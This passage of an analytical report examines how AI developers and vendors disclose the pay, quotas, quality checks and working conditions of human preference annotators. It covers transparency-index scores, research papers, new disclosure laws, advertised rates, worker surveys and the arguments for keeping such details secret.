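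Google's answers in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* mostly describe its general policy. Google cited guidelines it helped develop with the Partnership on AI (PAI), which recommend paying every worker above the local living wage and running a pilot before each project. It tried these on a few projects and later extended them to the wider company. The guidelines are a useful commitment, but they don't show what anyone who worked on Gemini 2.5 earned. Asked about instructions, Google cited a guideline that workers should receive them.

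Mercor's guide covers more of the list because it advises buyers on project design. It describes time caps and bonuses that a client could use, but not which ones Mercor's clients actually use. According to the guide, many leading laboratories among those clients pay by the hour.

A company can score high on the index without disclosing what it pays raters. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history, but Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that the company earned the points for instructions and labour practices by stating that it had created no new human data for its model. The scoring rules also give the labour point to a developer that says it doesn't know how its data workers are paid or protected. Mercor's clients couldn't honestly use that exemption for pay, because according to Mercor's guide, vendor and client set the annotators' pay together.

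Meta's use of paid raters is less clear. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists four ways in which Meta acquired data for Llama 4: public datasets, web crawling, licences and its own products. Annotators aren't on the list, but Meta's general page about training data mentions "human ratings" as one kind of label it may use. These two sources don't show whether paid raters influenced Llama 4, or how much.

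The two Chinese developers in the index, DeepSeek and Alibaba, each earned two of the 12 points for data acquisition, so neither can have answered all three questions about human data. Neither supplied its own report, and a Chinese-speaking researcher checked their documents. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned no points for data acquisition.

These scores also came from raters, and Wan and colleagues report how often the raters agreed, the sort of figure that the laboratories leave out. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and question, and they agreed on 89.4% of them before discussing the rest. Wan and colleagues then showed every company its provisional scores, and the companies' replies raised the average by nearly ten points. This suggests that much information was missing or unclear at first and that a company's willingness to engage affects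 its score.

### Research papers are more open

Developers and vendors often disclose much more when they publish research. The paper on Meta's preference project gives the range of hourly pay, quotes part of the instructions and explains how auditors checked the work. NVIDIA named both its vendors and stated its rule on AI tools, but it gave only the factors that determine the pay rate, not the rate itself. Petrova and colleagues at Prolific published their hourly rate and recruitment quotas.

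Academic custom probably explains some of the difference. The author checklist at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, covers participants' instructions and compensation. No similar custom governs system cards. Researchers who release a dataset also want other people to use it, and those people need to know how the annotators worked to use preference data sensibly. A laboratory that keeps its labels private doesn't have that reason to explain them.

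Companies have published details about rater pay without obvious harm, which weakens the argument that such details are too sensitive to publish. But these disclosures don't show what raters are paid for work on commercial models. Meta might pay more or less when it trains a product than it did in a study of how preferences vary between countries, and it might use a different vendor.

### Has disclosure shrunk?

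OpenAI used to publish more about its raters. Its 2022 paper on InstructGPT explained how it had screened its team of about 40 contractors, hired through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, and reported that they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The answers compiled for o3 three years later contain no comparable information.

Anthropic reported in its 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant that its crowd workers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, an unflattering figure it could easily have left out. Stanford CRFM acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier RLHF work included detailed instructions for annotators, but gave no point for them because nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether they still apply.

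In a response for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) pointed to the "extensive information" about fine-tuning in its Llama 2 paper, which described how Meta had collected more than a million comparisons. The OSAI Index (2025), which tracks the openness of AI models, lists a model card for Llama 4 but no datasheet, a standard form for documenting a dataset. The form's suggested questions include how much crowd workers were paid.

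The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The drop is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the questions for 2025. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several stricter. For instance, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives as an example the question of whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. In 2025 wages became part of the combined question about pay, location and protections, so a company that published its rates and nothing else would have lost a point without disclosing any less.

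Human labour was one of the three areas with the most new information in 2024, but the improvement was partly illusory because much of that information came from companies clarifying that they didn't use any. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) still lists data labour in its abstract among the subjects on which most or all developers remained opaque in both years.

Participation gives a clearer sign of decline. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports. In 2025, only seven of 23 did. Anthropic and Mistral, which had both prepared reports the year before, were among those that did not, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy.

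The large laboratories now publish less than they did in 2022 and 2023 about how they choose annotators and how well annotators agree. Disclosure of annotator pay for commercial models hasn't fallen much, because the laboratories disclosed little about it to begin with.

### What the law requires

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish information about their training data. According to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, this includes the sources and owners of the datasets and the number and types of data points. For labelled data, the statute defines the type of data point as the type of label. A developer that used preference data should therefore mention human ratings or something similar, as Meta's page does. It doesn't have to disclose who the raters were or what they earned.

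Compliance may also be half-hearted. Johnston argues that Anthropic's disclosure under the law looks entirely AI-generated, judging by its headings and bulleted lists, and that Anthropic's competitors aren't taking the law seriously either. Style is weak evidence of who wrote something, as it is when vendors try to catch annotators using chatbots, and a document written by a chatbot could still be accurate. More importantly, even a careful disclosure would leave out most of the eight facts.

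The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the EU's AI Office. Developers must do this even if they have not signed the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to make training data more transparent, and they may do so for some kinds of data. Google (2026) filled in fields about how its web crawlers behave and when it collected data for Gemini.

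The template also has a section on synthetic data, which AI models generate. In its summary for the model Muse Spark, Meta (2026) reported that a collection of AI models had produced ideal responses, "golden training datasets" and image captions. Mercor hired Katya and several hundred others to write ideal responses too. The template requires developers to report when a model writes these responses, and to name the model if it is on the market, but it doesn't require them to report a human writer's wage, her time limit or the rules for rejecting her work.

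Google's voluntary answers to Stanford have the same imbalance. Google identified the Gemini families that generate its synthetic data and explained the data's purpose, earning both available points, but it declined to identify its sources of human data.

Both laws deal mainly with where data comes from, which matters to copyright holders and to people whose personal information might be in it. Neither was meant to regulate pay. A legislature that wanted to know how pay affects labels would have to ask separately for the pay unit, the time limits and the rejection rules.

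### Advertised rates

Because laboratories disclose so little, most public figures for annotators' pay come from job advertisements. On December 4, 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the job board AITraining.jobs, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The table shows the platforms with the highest and lowest median rates in four fields.

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median |
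|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of these gaps arise because the platforms hire in different countries, but they remain large when the job board counts only roles open to US residents. Among those roles, the best-paying platform for a typical kind of work advertises 4.35 times as much pay as the worst-paying one. Platforms may also put quite different jobs in the same category. For example, "medicine and nursing" can cover work done by a hospital consultant and work done by a nursing student.

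The rates that attract press coverage are higher still. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a condensed matter physics expert and up to $120 for a software engineer.

The median advertised rate can differ widely from the median worker's rate because it counts each advertisement once, regardless of how many people are hired. Suppose a platform posts nine specialist roles at $150 an hour and hires two people for each. It also posts one general role at $15 and hires 500 people. Its median advertised rate is $150, although 500 of its 518 workers earn $15. Correcting for this requires knowing how many people were hired through each advertisement, which platforms rarely publish.

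### What workers earn

An advertised rate also leaves out unpaid hours. Suppose a vendor advertises $50 an hour. In her first week, an annotator does 20 hours of paid work, spends four unpaid hours on a qualifying test and six waiting for tasks, and loses 5% of her pay because the vendor rejects some of her work. She earns $950 for 30 hours, or $31.67 an hour. The $50 job in Reboot's essay would have averaged $37.50 an hour even without unpaid hours, if the lower-paid reviewing tasks took as long as the others.

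The totals that companies report don't show how much raters earn per hour or how evenly the money is divided. Mercor says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts their number at 30,000. That averages about $133 each a day, which could be nine hours' work at $15 an hour or 80 minutes at $100. A few specialists could also be receiving most of the money.

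Communications Workers of America and its partners surveyed workers directly. The median wage was $15 an hour, or $22,620 a year at the median number of paid hours, assuming no gaps between projects. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. The median wage is far below the advertised $400 an hour, but the two figures probably describe different people. The 2025 survey included workers such as Google's search raters, whereas many of the advertisements are for specialists in late 2026. Workers with grievances were probably also more likely to respond.

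Company and worker accounts of pay can conflict even when both are accurate. Google cites guidelines that recommend paying above the local living wage. Kirn Gill II, a search quality rater who works on Google products, told the union that low-paid people were building the industry's trillion-dollar systems. An hourly wage above an official living-wage estimate can still leave someone struggling if she gets only 20 hours of work a week. If Google published the rates, hours and living-wage estimates it uses, others could check whether its vendors follow the guidelines.

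Workers can't easily supply the missing facts. The survey's organizers complain that restrictive confidentiality agreements discourage data workers from speaking about their conditions. Many annotators also don't know which laboratory they work for, so even those willing to talk may be unable to link their pay to a particular chatbot.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic told Stanford that details of its human data sources are proprietary, and that keeping them private protects its competitive position and intellectual property. This argument is reasonable for some details, because a rival that knew which specialists Anthropic was hiring might guess what it planned to improve next and could try to hire the same people. The argument is weaker for ordinary pay rates, since vendors already post thousands of them on public job boards. A pay range for a whole project, like the one in Meta's research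 paper, would reveal little about any particular plan.

The price that a laboratory pays its vendor is more sensitive than the annotators' wage, because it reveals the vendor's profit. The wage can be disclosed without revealing the price, unless the vendor charges a known percentage of wages. According to Mercor's guide, a vendor paid a fixed price per task has a particular reason to hide how it produces the data, since it makes more money by finding cheaper workers and doing less review. This incentive is real, although Mercor is criticizing its competitors here.

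Google told Stanford that it withholds detailed information about its training data because attackers could use it to reconstruct or manipulate the data. An attacker who knew which vendor supplied Gemini's labels could apply for work there and submit harmful ones. This is a fair reason to withhold vendors' names and detailed instructions, although anyone can already apply to the large vendors and hope to be placed on an important project. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing, say, that annotators earned $30 an hour or agreed on 70% of pairs.

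Vendors may also have a legal reason not to publish their quotas. Mercor recommends hiring annotators as contractors, who must have some freedom over when and how they work. A vendor that published a strict daily quota might give its contractors evidence that they are really employees, with rights to overtime and a minimum wage. Keeping quotas secret for this reason protects the vendor but does not improve the quality of the labels.

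The best argument for secrecy is that annotators could use published information to pass the checks without working carefully. How much it would help them depends on which facts are published.

| Fact | Safe to publish | Better withheld or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Vendors' names, after the project ends | The client's identity, while annotators are judging its model |
| Pay unit and rate | Hourly or piece rate, range of pay, unpaid hours | The vendor's fee |
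| Quotas and time limits | All of them | Nothing |
| Bonus and rejection rules | Amounts, share of work rejected, results of appeals | Nothing that annotators need to know to be paid |
| Checks | Types of check and roughly how many items they cover | Gold questions in use, and which items repeat |
| Agreement achieved | Figures before and after filtering | Nothing |
| Selection of annotators | Requirements, countries, number who left | Answers to entry tests, personal details |
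| Use of AI tools | What annotators may use, and for what | Methods of detecting banned use |

Most of the list is harmless to publish. Annotators already know their own pay, quotas and time limits, so publishing these gives them no new way to cheat, and agreement figures describe work that is already finished.

The identity of the laboratory that commissioned the labels is an exception, because a vendor that names its client before labelling ends would unblind the annotators. That reason no longer applies once labelling is over, so the laboratory could name the vendor in the system card, which is usually published later. If the same annotators go straight on to the next version of the model, the laboratory could wait a little longer.

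It is less clear whether a vendor should disclose how often it checks annotators' work. Suppose guessing saves an annotator eight minutes on a comparison, worth $2 at $15 an hour. When she guesses on a gold question, she gets it wrong half the time, and each wrong answer costs her $40 in lost bonus. If one item in ten is a gold question, guessing costs her an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × $40, or $2, so she gains nothing. If only one in 100 is, the average cost is 20 cents and she comes out $1.80 ahead. A vendor that checks one item in 100 may get careful work only because annotators believe it checks more often, and publishing the true rate would remove their incentive to be careful.

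That is a real drawback, but it affects vendors whose checks are too weak for the bonus they offer. They can add gold questions or raise the bonus. Relying on annotators to hold a false belief is risky anyway, because they compare notes in chat groups, and someone who has judged 1,000 pairs may work out roughly how many were tests.

Disclosing pass marks raises a similar difficulty, since Ho and colleagues' proofreaders did worse when they knew the exact target. A vendor could hide the pass mark, but then annotators couldn't tell whether the vendor had treated them fairly. A linear bonus has no pass mark, so the vendor can publish the amount it pays per correct answer.

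Publishing these details wouldn't by itself improve the labels. Amazon's sellers disclosed free products, but the inflated ratings still misled shoppers. The readers of a system card are more likely to include researchers who know how piece rates can bias labels, but even they would learn only that a bias was possible. To find out how large it was, they would need the labels or information from someone who had seen them.

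A laboratory could let an outside auditor examine the labels, gold questions and pay records in confidence. One of the index's questions is whether any financially independent organization has direct access to a model's training data. OpenAI didn't answer it for o3, and Google declined to answer it for Gemini 2.5, again for security reasons. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement would be a smaller security risk than a public document. The auditor could check, for example, whether annotators on a piece rate chose longer answers more often than those paid by the hour.

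Vendors have to replace gold questions regularly, and a retired question no longer needs to be secret. If a vendor published a sample of retired questions with their official answers, outsiders could check whether those answers were really certain. They could also check whether the longer response was the wrong one often enough to catch a rater who always picked it.
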